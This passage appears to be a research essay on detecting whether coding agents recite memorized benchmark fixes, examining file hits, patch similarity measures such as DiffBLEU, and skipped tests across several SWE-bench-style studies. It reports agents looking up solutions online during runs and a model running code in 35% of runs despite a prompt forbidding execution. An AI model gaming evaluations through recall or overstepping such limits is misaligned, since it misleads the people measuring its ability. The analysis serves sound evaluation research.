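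The tests also leave out cues that an agent gets during a run. A single directory listing gives an agent much the same information as the file list, and with the file list Claude 3.5 found a correct file for most issues it could never have seen. Under a strict definition, an agent that lists a directory and then opens the right file has not made a direct hit, because the file's name was in the listing. A looser definition that ignores listings would count these cases as direct hits, which would then be very common even without contamination. A detector should use the strict definition or report the two counts separately.

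### Innocent reasons for a short search

The simplest innocent explanation is that the task named the file. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) leaves file and function names out of its tasks on the grounds that agents given these names skip exploration. A detector can check for this by searching the issue text, as Liang and colleagues did.

A model may also go straight to the right file because it knows how a famous project is laid out. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a small set of well-known repositories, which is close to ideal for a model that knows where things usually are. Predictable file names can also help a model that has never seen the project. For example, a bug in a username validator is likely to be in a file with "validators" in its name.

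The scaffold may also have done the search. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a survey of the systems behind the public rankings, SWE-Fixer first retrieves files by matching keywords and then has a model choose the faulty ones. Composio SWE-Kit gives its agent a tool that builds a structured map of the code. If the log omits such a step, the agent appears to have found the right file without searching, even though the scaffold guided it there. Anyone treating a direct edit as a sign of memory therefore needs the full text that the scaffold gave the model.

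Finally, models differ in how much code they read at a time. ContextBench ran four models with the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and counted the steps in which they retrieved code. GPT-5 took 5.9 steps per task, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 7.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 14.4, and Devstral 2 took 22.2. But GPT-5 read about 119 lines per step against Devstral 2's 12, or roughly 700 lines per task against 270. A detector that counted only steps would therefore flag GPT-5 for recitation just because it reads more code at a time.

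The scaffold has a similar effect. With GPT-5 as the model, 71% of the files that the agent retrieved were relevant under mini-SWE-agent, but only 34% were under Prometheus, a scaffold that searches a graph of the repository. Any threshold for "too little exploration" therefore has to be specific to a model and scaffold.

### The right file is a low bar

Finding the right file is one of the easier parts of the task. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared three agents' patches with the reference patches on SWE-bench Verified and a smaller subset, SWE-bench Lite. Even among failed runs, 72% to 81% of the patches changed every file that the reference patch changes. These runs produced no working fix, so editing the right file is weak evidence that an agent knew the answer, and the informative part is that the agent did not search for the file first.

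Measuring whether an agent finds the right lines, not just the right file, might be more useful. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports on SWE-Explore, a benchmark of 848 tasks from 203 projects that scores only the search for relevant code. Its reference answers are mainly the passages that several successful runs read before fixing the bug. General-purpose coding agents ranked the right file early but covered only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines.

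If finding the right lines is that hard, then opening a 2,000-line file at exactly the function that needs changing, without having searched for it, is more surprising than just opening the right file. This makes it a promising, stricter version of the sign. But SWE-Explore measured agents that could search, and it counted lines worth reading, not lines that needed editing. Liang and colleagues and Prathifkumar and colleagues tested only for the right file, not the right function. Nobody has measured how often a model can name the right function on an unseen task without looking, and for a well-known project it could be quite often.

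### Exploration on seen and unseen tasks

The obvious experiment is to compare how much agents explore before their first edit on tasks they have probably seen and on tasks they cannot have seen. No published study appears to have done this. Chen and colleagues came closest by comparing original and disguised repositories. An agent that remembers the path `django/forms/models.py` cannot use it in a disguised copy where that path does not exist.

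On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise made agents take many more actions. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11.3 actions per task to 19.8, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 46 to 100. For both models, more than 80% of the extra actions were navigating, searching, reading or probing. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. Rewording the issue made little difference to the two GPT models tested, though DeepSeek took a third more actions.

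The researchers then tried 110 tasks that people had created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. On these, the disguise increased the number of actions the model took by only 8%, and the share of tasks it solved stayed at 17%, whereas on Verified it had fallen from 47% to 36%. If the disguise had only made the code confusing to read, it should have slowed the model on the new tasks as well. The model had probably been saving effort on Verified by recognizing what it saw.

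It is less clear what the model recognized. The new tasks were much harder, and many may have come from projects the model hardly knew, so the disguise would have had less familiarity to remove. Chen and colleagues also found that, among the new tasks, the disguise added more effort in old, widely used projects. The model could not have memorized those fixes, so at least some of the effort it saved without the disguise came from knowing the project, which is the innocent explanation.

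This fits with Liang and colleagues' finding that models did no better on new issues from SWE-bench's projects than on issues from NumPy or pandas. The comparison suggests that being in SWE-bench gives a project no special advantage. It can't show whether models do better on famous projects than on obscure ones, because all of these projects are famous.

Chen and colleagues counted actions over whole runs. They did not count those before the first edit separately, which they could do by reanalysing their existing logs. A drop in exploration before the edit would be better evidence for the sign than a drop in the total, because the total also includes reading after failed attempts.

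### How often a direct hit happens without memory

On newer issues that didn't give the path, the models Liang and colleagues tested named the right file 39% of the time on average and 50% at best. On SWE-rebench issues from after training ended, some of which may have given the path, the models Prathifkumar and colleagues tested found at least one correct file 30% to 39% of the time. So if models from 2024 and 2025 had always acted on their first guess, they would have gone straight to a correct file on perhaps a third to a half of unseen tasks at most. Current models can probably guess better.

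The actual rate of direct hits depends on how often an agent acts on its guess without looking, which nobody has measured. If an agent did so 10% of the time, whatever the source of its guess, and its guesses were right at the average rates of 39% on new issues and 59% on Verified, it would make direct hits in about 4% of runs on new issues and 6% on Verified. Direct hits would be only one and a half times as common on the leaked tasks, and most of them there would not come from memory.

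But an agent may well be more likely to skip the search when it remembers the file than when it guesses. Suppose it skips the search for 10% of its good guesses and half of the files it remembers. If 39 of the 59 percentage points on Verified are guesses and 20 are memories, direct hits would occur in about 14% of runs, against 4% on new issues, and most direct hits on Verified would come from memory. A direct hit would then be fairly good evidence of memory, whereas it is nearly worthless if the agent skips the search equally often for guesses and memories. The published experiments don't favour either assumption.

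Direct misses in the logs could also help separate memory from guessing. An agent that relies on guesses will sometimes go straight to the wrong file or try to open a path that does not exist. If it does this often on new tasks but almost never on public ones, memory is a better explanation for its direct hits on the public tasks than good guessing. If it misses equally often on both, its direct hits are probably guesses too.

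A good experiment would use one model and one scaffold on issues from the same projects, some dated before the model's training data ends and some after. It would leave out issues that give the path, match the rest by the number of files in the fix, and count direct hits and direct misses in each group. Even if the older issues had clearly more direct hits, this would show only that the agent remembered where the fix goes.

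## Does a near-copy of the reference patch show memory?

An agent that remembers where a fix goes may still have to work out what to write there. A patch that closely matches the reference should be better evidence of recitation than the choice of file, because a patch contains many more decisions, such as conditions, names, comments and the order of the lines. But solvers who have never seen the reference will also match it on the parts that any correct fix needs, so the strength of the evidence depends on which decisions match. This is hard to see from the usual similarity scores.

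### Four ways to compare two patches

Suppose a Python function crashes when someone asks for an item past the end of a list. The reference patch adds two lines:

```
if index >= len(items):
    return None
```

An agent adds two lines that do the same thing:

```
if len(items) <= index:
    return None
```

Jaccard similarity is the number of added lines that the two patches share, divided by the number of distinct added lines in the two patches combined. Here they share one line out of three, so the score is 33%. Lines that differ by even one character count as different lines.

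Sequence matching finds the longest run of characters that the patches have in common, then looks for more matches on either side of it. The score, 77% here, is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the patches.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation research, compares runs of one to four tokens. Nine of the agent's ten tokens also appear in the reference patch, but only one of its seven four-token runs does. The geometric mean of the matching shares for the four lengths is 40%. This is close to the five-token measure that Liang and colleagues used to score rewritten functions.

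The last method compares syntax trees, so formatting doesn't matter. Each patch parses to an if-statement containing a comparison and a return. The trees share the return and the call to `len`, but the comparisons differ because the agent swapped the two sides of the comparison.

So two patches that behave identically are 33%, 40% or 77% similar, depending on the measure.

### A common guard and a copied comment

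If the agent had written the developer's exact two lines, every measure would give 100%, but the match would still be poor evidence of memory. According to the error message, the index is out of range. The standard fix is to check the length, and there are only a few ways to write that check.

Now take another invented task, in which the reference patch adds 20 lines to a shop's checkout program. One of them is a comment:

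```
# Old tills send -1 for an empty basket, so keep this until Leeds replaces its scanners.
```

An agent's patch, also 20 lines long, contains this comment word for word but shares no other line with the developer's patch. The Jaccard similarity is one line in 39, or less than 3%. Yet if neither the issue nor the repository mentions tills in Leeds, the agent has almost certainly seen the developer's patch.

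The strength of a match as evidence of memory depends on how often an agent without the answer would produce it. Suppose solvers write the exact length check in half of their runs and reciters write it in all of theirs. Finding the check then doubles the odds of recitation. If the base rate is 10%, the probability of recitation rises only to 18%. Suppose also that reciters keep the comment in one run in ten, while solvers would write it in one run in a million. Finding the comment multiplies the odds by 100,000 and raises the probability above 99.9%.

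A missing comment tells us very little, because nine out of ten reciters in this example leave it out.

Mistakes in a reference patch can be as distinctive as odd comments. Shen and colleagues describe a recorded fix for a memory error in the graphics library Skia. The fix only changes how the program interprets the test input, which stops the crash but leaves the fault in place. Someone who had worked out the fault would have no reason to make that change, so an agent that made it would probably be reciting.

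In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) consider patch similarity an unreliable test of contamination because a model can infer a similar patch from the issue without having memorized it. They also note that a model that has memorized the logic of a fix can express it in different code. Long agent runs make this second problem worse because the agent may revise its patch many times.

Their own method asks a model to complete snippets of code from a repository, and two of its rules for choosing snippets would also work for details of a patch. First, the text to be completed must be distinctive, meaning that few repositories in a large reference collection contain it. Second, it must be hard to predict from the context. Formally, the conditional entropy H(*t* | *q*), the uncertainty about the target text *t* given the preceding text *q*, must be at least some threshold. The comment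 about Leeds would pass both rules, but a null check, which tests whether a value is missing, fails the first because so many projects contain one.

They also require several matches, since one could be luck. If a model that had never seen the code would match each of *n* snippets with probability *P*, its chance of *k* or more matches is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *P*^*i* (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *i*) for *i* from *k* to *n*. With *P* = 0.1, four or more matches out of ten would happen about 1.3% of the time. The formula assumes the matches are independent, which is only roughly true. A developer who names one variable `user_obj` will probably name another `group_obj`, so an agent that guesses the first name will probably guess the second.

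### PatchBench's similarity score

Shen and colleagues used patch similarity to estimate how often agents recite security fixes. They studied SEC-bench, a set of 300 tasks in C and C++. Each task has a program with a known vulnerability, an input that makes it crash, and a report from a sanitizer (a tool that detects memory errors). An agent passes if the program no longer crashes on that input. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks, and Shen and colleagues examined whether recitation accompanied this high score.

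Its similarity measure, DiffBLEU, combines four scores. Let *Δr* be the reference patch, *Δc* the agent's patch, and *Cr* and *Cc* the relevant code around each:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(*Δr*, *Δc*) + 0.3 × weighted BLEU(*Δr*, *Δc*) + 0.2 × syntax match(*Cr*, *Cc*) + 0.2 × data-flow match(*Cr*, *Cc*)

Weighted BLEU gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`. The syntax match is the share of subtrees in the agent's code that also occur in the reference code. The data-flow match is the equivalent share for links between variables, such as the link between the line that sets a variable and a line that uses it. Before computing the BLEU scores, a program removes comments and literal values, and keeps added lines separate from removed ones. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorized if its DiffBLEU score is above 0.75.

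The score gives more weight to the parts of a patch that solvers converge on. Keywords are among the least distinctive tokens in a program. The surrounding code makes up 40% of the score, and an agent probably gets much of that 40% just by editing the same place as the developer. If the surrounding code matches perfectly, the two BLEU scores need to average only about 0.58 for the total to pass 0.75. The comment about Leeds would add nothing to the score, because the program deletes it.

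The study tested three models on their own and as the basis for agents. On its own, each model received the code that the developer patch changes, with the enclosing function or structure and the relevant macros, and had to write a patch without running anything. The agents had the whole repository, the crashing input, and commands to compile and test the program. The table shows the share of patches above the threshold.

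| Model | Model alone | Agent | Agent's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |

On average, the share rose from 11% to 25%, or from about 32 tasks to 74.

### Better recall or better repair

Shen and colleagues suggest that scaffolds may bring out more memorized content by giving a model better code context. This is plausible, because a model can often continue a memorized text once it is given the beginning. But the models working without a scaffold were already given the faulty function, which is probably the best cue for a memorized change to it. The agents had to find that function themselves.

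The agents' advantages would also have helped a model that remembered nothing. It could read neighbouring functions to see how the project reports errors, then do the same. It could compile a patch, watch it fail, and revise it until the crash stopped. If a bug has only a few good fixes, an agent with these advantages is more likely to write the same one as the developer.

The percentages also include patches that don't work. A broken patch will rarely resemble the developer's, so a model that fixes fewer bugs should have fewer close matches regardless of what it remembers. If GPT-5.6 Sol alone had passed 37% of the tasks, against Codex's 97.3%, and every close match was a passing patch, close matches would make up between 22% and 23% of the passing patches in both settings. The scaffold's apparent effect on memory would then disappear.

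The study's main example fits convergence at least as well as memory. To fix a bug in OpenEXR, a library for image files, Codex added the same guard as the developer, in the same place and with the same return value. But it wrote a different error message, added a comment of its own, and changed a loop bound that the developer had left alone. The bug and the function largely determine the parts that match, and the arbitrary parts differ. A reciting model could have paraphrased the message, but the example can be explained without memory.

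The crash reports also make agreement more likely. A report lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, and 81% of Codex's patches changed one of them. If the developer also made the repair there, the two patches would probably be similar. In 92 tasks the developer's fix was somewhere else, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function in the crash report. An agent reciting the developer's patch would not have needed to change those functions, so most of these runs look like attempts to solve the problem from the report.

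Convergence could therefore account for much of the rise from 11% to 25%, though some of the flagged patches may well be recited. The agents' logs would help to separate the two, because a reciting agent's first edit should already be close to the developer's patch, while a converging agent should often start further away and get closer as it compiles and tests. A more direct test would be to run the same agents on vulnerabilities that developers fixed after the models' training ended. Any patches above 0.75 on those tasks would be due to convergence, and their share could be subtracted from the 25%.

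### What "no false positives" was measured against

Shen and colleagues report that the 0.75 threshold produced no false positives, but their test checked whether flagged patches were similar to the developer's, not whether they were memorized. According to the appendix, Kimi K2.6, which is not in the main comparison, wrote patches for 100 tasks from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities. Three security researchers labelled each patch as similar or dissimilar to the developer's, based on control flow, use of variables and statements, and error handling. The team used the majority labels to set the threshold, then repeated the process on another 100 tasks to check it.

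A false positive in this test is a patch that scores above 0.75 but that most of the researchers consider dissimilar. Nobody checked whether Kimi K2.6 remembered any of the fixes. The test would still have found no false positives if the model had worked out every flagged patch from scratch. The result supports using DiffBLEU in place of human judgement of similarity, but it doesn't show how often similarity comes from memory.

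Even as a test of similarity, it is small. The researchers considered 1.1% of the unflagged patches similar (the false omission rate). If all 100 tasks produced a patch, that must be one patch out of 87 to 95, so only 5 to 13 patches were flagged. With ten flagged patches and no errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Shen and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion. They say they cannot identify particular memorized training data because companies do not disclose what they train on, and that the purpose of their study is to raise awareness of the problem.

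### Moving and rewriting old bugs

PatchBench itself consists of 213 moved and rewritten vulnerabilities from 32 projects, on which the old patch should fail.

To build a task, Shen and colleagues reverse the developer's patch to get a change that puts the bug back. They then look for the newest version of the project in which this change works. The program must compile, the crashing input must trigger the same error, and the developer's patch must still stop the crash.

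Since the old patch still works at this point, they rewrite the code around the bug without changing what it does. They rename variables, convert loops to other forms, swap blocks and operands, and insert distracting code. They also restructure each affected piece of code in a randomly chosen way, such as moving a condition into a new function. They make the same kinds of changes to the lines of the developer's patch, then edit the result by hand into a new reference patch. They drop tasks whose original fix misses the root cause and remove unrelated changes from the remaining fixes.

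On these tasks, DiffBLEU flagged none of the patches from Codex, 1.4% of those from Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.9% of those from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The earlier rates were between 22% and 28%, and the drop looks like strong evidence that the earlier matches came from memory.

However, the rewriting would also reduce matches that came from convergence, because the new reference patch contains artificially altered code. In the list example, swapping the two sides of the comparison alone lowered BLEU from 100% to 40%, so an agent that writes the fix in its most natural form may now score poorly. PatchBench also includes only bugs whose original fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. About 40% of the agents' patches scored zero, which Shen and colleagues interpret as edits in entirely different places from the reference patch.

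A low score does not rule out recitation either, because an agent that recited the old patch would also differ from the new reference. Comparing the agents' patches with the original developer patches would be a better check. An agent that used the old variable names, which no longer exist in the rewritten code, would reveal that it was reciting.

Codex passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of the PatchBench tasks when a patch only had to stop the original input from crashing the program. The sets contain different bugs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the high score on SEC-bench did not depend on remembered patches. Stopping one crash is easy, though, and memory could matter more for complete repairs. Codex solved only 59.2% of PatchBench under stricter checks, and there is no matching figure for SEC-bench.

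### SWE Atlas and the trouble with averages

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, looked for recitation in a Scale AI benchmark and found no clear evidence of it. They checked 70 refactoring tasks, where the agent reorganizes code without changing what it does, and 90 tasks where the agent writes tests. The refactoring tasks come from changes that projects had merged, so models may have seen the solutions. According to the paper, Anthropic already excludes tasks with signs of memorization from its headline scores on several SWE-bench versions.

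The screen covered only passing runs and used Jaccard similarity on added lines and sequence matching on the whole patch. For refactoring, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code averaged 0.51 on Jaccard and 0.68 on sequence matching, while GPT-5.4 in Codex averaged 0.35 and 0.61. For test writing, the averages were 0.08 to 0.11 on Jaccard and 0.14 to 0.18 on sequence matching.

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a model reciting the reference patches would produce a cluster of runs with similarity near 1.0. This is a good test for verbatim copying, especially because these patches are more than 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, so a solver would hardly ever match one exactly by chance.

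But they report averages, which can conceal a cluster of exact copies. If 30% of Claude Opus 4.6's passing runs were exact copies and the rest shared 30% of their lines with the reference patch, the average would still be 0.51. Plotting the scores of individual runs would show any such cluster. The paper says that the distribution is inconsistent with verbatim memorization, but also that the screen cannot prove the absence of contamination.

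There is no control set either, so it is hard to say whether 0.51 is high, and it may be normal for refactoring. An agent and a developer who move the same function to another file add the same lines, and 64% of the tasks specify an interface that the new code must have. Test writing leaves much more freedom in names, set-up and the choice of cases. GPT-5.4 in Codex had an average overlap with the reference of 0.35 on refactoring and 0.08 on test writing, so a threshold set on one kind of task would be badly wrong for the other.

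Because the agents had internet access, the researchers also searched their tool calls for attempts to look up solutions. Agents had searched for content on GitHub in four of 210 trials, and all four of those trials failed. The matches in the passing runs are therefore unlikely to come from solutions looked up during the run, though we can't tell from this what the models remembered.

### Fifty-three close matches in DDBench

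Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the closest matches individually in *DDBench*, a benchmark of 60 old bugs from 13 distributed systems (programs that run as several cooperating processes, often on different machines). Ten models attempted the bugs, all using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

The researchers compared 204 passing patches with the developers' fixes. For the 155 that shared at least one line with the fix and could be fully parsed, they used syntax trees. Of these, five (3.2%) contained the developer's fix, and another 38 (24.5%) were logically equivalent to it but not identical.

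Together these make up 28% of the parsed patches, close to the 25% that Shen and colleagues flagged. The studies used different measures and counted different groups of patches, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, both teams found that roughly a quarter of patches made much the same repair as the developer, and they drew opposite conclusions. Shen and colleagues counted such patches as memorized, while Yan and colleagues asked why they were similar.

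A manual audit covered the 53 patches closest to the developers' fixes. Of these, 47 were for the same six bugs, which the auditors judged to have few natural fixes. Convergence would produce this pattern, since different models would arrive at the same answer for those bugs and vary on others. The pattern also fits earlier work, cited in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, in which agents' patches differed more from developers' fixes on complex problems than on simple ones.

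Memory could produce a similar concentration if those six fixes were short or well known enough for every model to learn them. Concluding that a bug has few fixes because several models wrote the same patch also risks circular reasoning, since the models may all remember the same fix. It would be fairer to have engineers who hadn't seen the fixes or the agents' patches solve the six bugs. If they wrote the same patches, convergence would be the better explanation.

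Yan and colleagues also checked whether agents did better on older bugs or more popular projects, as one would expect if memory were helping. A bug's pass rate had a correlation of −0.109 with the date of its fix and 0.014 with the project's popularity on GitHub, both weak. But with at most 60 bugs, the data are also compatible with a correlation of about −0.35 between pass rate and date, a moderate advantage for older bugs. The conclusion that there is "no strong evidence of memorization" is therefore fair, but it doesn't establish that the models did not recite.

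*Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025) also reports a low count. Its researchers manually inspected 218 passing patches from their agent and judged three to be memorized. Human readers can notice an odd comment that DiffBLEU deletes, but they can't tell a length check the agent remembered from one it worked out.

### Checking a match against the actions

Yan and colleagues describe an audit of patches and explain the 47 matches by arguing that the six bugs seem to have few natural fixes. The agents' trajectories could test that explanation because they record how each agent arrived at its patch.

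An audit of the agent's actions would list the details its patch shares with the reference patch, then search the earlier part of the log for a source of each one. If the agent had read another file that mentions the Leeds scanners, the copied comment would no longer be evidence of memory. If it had read a neighbouring function with the same length check, it probably copied the project's style. Details with no source in the log would still be evidence of memory, but weaker evidence the more easily a solver could have invented them.

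Auditors could also check whether the agent's earlier actions explain how it reached the developer's fix. They do if the agent first tries two other repairs and sees them fail, but not if it writes the fix in its first edit, before it has seen any sign of the cause. The amount of exploration is harder to interpret. On DDBench's hardest bugs, agents made their first edit at step 32 on average, but at step 21 when they also received logs and notes from an earlier investigation. A close match after little exploration may therefore just mean that the agent had good information.

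This procedure would be inconclusive for many small fixes. Half of the developers' fixes for DDBench's hardest bugs change eight lines or fewer, and a correct patch of that size may contain no arbitrary detail. An agent that worked out the fix and one that recited it from memory could both submit that patch, so the auditors would have only the agent's actions as evidence.

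## Does skipping tests or reasoning show memory?

Tests and written reasoning are the easiest steps for a reciter to skip, and their absence is visible in the log even when the patch is too short to contain any arbitrary detail. But solvers skip them too, often with little harm, so skipping them is useful evidence of recitation only if reciters do it clearly more often.

### Which tests a solver needs

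An agent needs a test run if the run would resolve an uncertainty that the agent could not resolve by reading code. A test run here means running any code to see how it behaves, from a two-line script to the project's whole test suite.

The fix for the username bug, django-11099, hardly needs a test. It replaces `$` with `\Z`, and Python's documentation covers both. A model that knows the language can predict that the new pattern will reject a username ending in a line break, so the lack of a test in its log doesn't show whether it remembered the fix.

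Suppose instead that a program crashes about once a day because two threads write to the same cache, and the missing lock could plausibly go in either of two places. Running the program under heavy load would show which place is right, but reading the code doesn't. An agent that adds the right lock and submits without running anything either guessed, with a one-in-two chance of being right, or knew the answer. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) also gives race conditions as an example of bugs that one has to observe in a running program.

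Most tasks lie in between. In the invented solver's run on django-14725, one of Django's own tests revealed that a function did not pass the new setting along. A more careful reader could have found the mistake by following the function calls. So whether a test is needed depends on the agent as well as the task, and stronger models need fewer tests.

### How much agents gain from test files

The most direct evidence on the value of tests comes from *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that disguised repositories. The paper analyses 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether, when and how to test. In the 3,000 runs with this prompt, the six models differed greatly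 in how often they wrote a new test file.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

A detector that treated a missing test file as a sign of recitation would mostly measure the models' testing habits. It would flag 350 of GPT-5.2's 359 passing runs and 3 of MiniMax M2's 305.

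GPT-5.2 wrote no test file in 138 of the 141 tasks it failed, where it presumably did not remember a working fix. This is evidence that remembered fixes are not the reason it writes so few test files, even though it did recall the `edit_only` parameter.

The count also leaves out the project's existing tests and short checks typed directly into the command line, because it includes only new Python files with test-like names. GPT-5.2 may have run many of these uncounted tests and checks.

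For the other 2,000 runs, the researchers changed the prompt to tell GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one test file per task, and Kimi and DeepSeek to write none. GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93% of the tasks and solved 359 of 500, the same number as before, gaining 27 tasks and losing 27 others. Gemini solved 5 fewer tasks, DeepSeek 9 fewer and Kimi 13 fewer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents based on their source code, cites Kimi's loss of 2.6 percentage points as the largest change in results from adding or removing testing.

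That is the largest difference observed, and the true effect could be larger. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen, Peng and colleagues say that their results do not establish that agents do equally well without test files. The averages also include tasks on which the agents ignored the new instruction. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it solved 21 fewer, a loss of 5.6 points. Those tasks are not a random sample, so the larger loss could partly reflect which tasks were included.

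The experiment suggests that writing new test files adds little. It doesn't show the same for running code, because agents in all these runs could still execute the project's own tests.

### How much agents gain from running code

Ludwig and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with and without any execution of the project's code.

| Model | With execution | Without execution | Loss in points |
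|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 69.5% | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.3% | 56.9% | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6% | 59.4% | 10.2 |
| SWE-Hero-32B (their own) | 62.2% | 57.7% | 4.5 |

Running code clearly helps more than writing test files. Yet MiniMax-M2.5 still solved 87% as many tasks without running code, so it didn't need tests for most of the tasks it can solve, and it is ordinary for a strong model to pass without a single test.

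The quality of the tests also matters. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests and another uses the results to improve its repair. GPT-5.6's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7% with tests it wrote itself. A smaller Qwen model's score fell from 61.2% to 57.3% with its own tests, but rose to 65.3% with GPT-5.6's. Feedback from the benchmark's hidden tests raised both models' scores by 8.2 points. So even an ideal test would have changed the result for only about one task in twelve, and an agent that writes poor tests may do better to skip them.

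GPT-5.6's tests helped much less on SWE-bench Pro, where they added only 0.7 points while the hidden tests added 11.8. Pro's longer tasks may be harder to test. Or GPT-5.6 may remember some of Verified's hidden tests and write similar ones, in which case memory would show up in the tests an agent writes rather than in those it skips.

A more serious problem with using these results as evidence about solvers is that they all come from public benchmarks, mostly Verified, whose fixes models have partly memorized. If a model can write a remembered fix without checking it, taking away its tests will lower its score only slightly. The results would therefore look much the same whether capable agents rarely need tests or remember the answers.

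Ludwig and colleagues also ran their comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages, which offers a rough check. Without execution, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 16.9 points lower on Multilingual and 10.7 points lower on Verified, as one would expect if memory were making up for missing tests on Verified. But the two Qwen models dropped about the same amount on both benchmarks, and SWE-Hero-32B dropped less on Multilingual. The Multilingual fixes are also public, so models could have memorized them too. Tasks from after the models' training would give a clearer answer. If losing execution lowered scores much more on those than on equally hard Verified tasks, memory would probably be making up for missing tests on Verified.

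The same method could identify which tasks need a test. Researchers could ban execution and look for tasks that a model usually passes but almost always fails under the ban. The model must not have seen the fix, because if it remembered the fix, it would pass without running anything and the test would look unnecessary. If another model of similar ability then passed those tasks without running any code, memory would be a serious possibility.

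### Finding missing tests in a log

A detector first needs a rule for what counts as a test. Shu and colleagues, who studied runs from five combinations of model and scaffold, use two rules relevant to this sign.

Their first rule checks whether a recognized validation command, such as a test run, comes after the last source edit and within the final five actions. Runs without one lack what they call formal tail validation. This group included 63.2% of passing runs and 58.2% of failing runs. With a sign this common, most alarms would be false. If 10% of passing runs were recited and the rule flagged all of them, only about 16% of the flagged passing runs would be recited.

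The rule also flags some runs that included a test, because the test came too far from the end to count. For example, an agent might run the test suite right after its last edit, see it pass, then take five more actions to delete scratch files and review its changes.

The second rule flags a run if the agent's final message claims the bug is fixed but no successful validation command follows the last edit. It flagged 7.6% of the solved runs and 9.5% of the failed ones. This rule depends on recognizing a successful test, which the program apparently does badly. About 38% of all runs had a validation command near the end, but the program found a passing one anywhere in the log in less than 5% of runs in each of the five set-ups. It is unlikely that nearly all of those tests failed.

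Shu and colleagues also applied the same rules to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Passing runs lacked late validation more often than failing runs on Verified, but less often on Pro. This reversal would make sense if agents passed Verified tasks from memory and didn't need to check their work. But the Pro tasks are also harder, and agents seem to test more when they are struggling. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that agents executed their new test files 6.5 times per failed task and 4.8 times per solved task. Missing tests may therefore be a sign of an easy task, and easy tasks are also the kind with short fixes that a model could memorize.

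*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) labels every action in the log as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). Running `pytest`, a common testing tool, counts as verification, and searching with `grep` always counts as exploration. Other labels depend on what the agent has already done. Reading a file normally counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 sample actions, and the labelling program matched 93.8% of the labels on which they reached a consensus.

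The rule about rereading suits the tool's purpose of judging how orderly a run was. It is too lenient for detecting missing tests, because an agent can reread its own patch without running anything.

Among 1,136 passing runs on 47 Verified tasks, Sahoo and colleagues classified 122 as "Lucky", meaning that the agent reached a correct patch by a poor process. Only 19 of these, or 1.7% of all passing runs, were short and contained no verification. Sahoo and colleagues attributed these 19 runs to overconfidence and found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate number of them. An agent reciting a memorized fix would also submit a short, correct patch without checking it, so the labels cannot distinguish overconfidence from recitation.

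The count of 19 runs is also a minimum, because the tool compares each run with other passing runs on the same task. An unverified run that resembles them closely enough will score too well to count as Lucky. If most agents recited the fix for some task, reciting would look like the normal way to solve it.

On SWE-bench Verified alone, the share of runs with "missing" tests varies from under 2% to over 97%, depending on the model and the definition of "missing". As with exploration, a detector's baseline would have to be specific to the model and scaffold, but for tests it would also have to be specific to the definition.

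### Habits of testing and not testing

Training can make an agent skip tests even when it doesn't remember the fix. Ludwig and colleagues trained their SWE-ZERO agents, which are smaller models, on 300,000 runs in which a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, repaired code without executing any of it. The largest SWE-ZERO agent solves 57.5% of SWE-bench Verified. A second stage of training, on about 13,000 runs with execution, turns these agents into SWE-HERO agents, which write and run tests to check their patches.

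The SWE-ZERO agents also skip execution when they are evaluated. Ludwig and colleagues report that the agents finish in fewer turns "by bypassing the execution and test-validation cycle". Their training could explain this, but so could an evaluation that did not let them run code. Letting them run code in a working environment would show which explanation is right. If they still ran nothing, skipped tests would not indicate memory in these agents, because they would skip tests on both remembered and unseen tasks.

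A detector that treats skipped tests as a sign of memory will also miss a model that recites a fix but runs tests anyway. The larger model's prompt prohibited running Python code for any purpose and listed the forbidden commands, but the researchers still had to discard 35% of its runs because it had tried to execute something. A model that runs tests when told not to will probably also test a fix it remembers.

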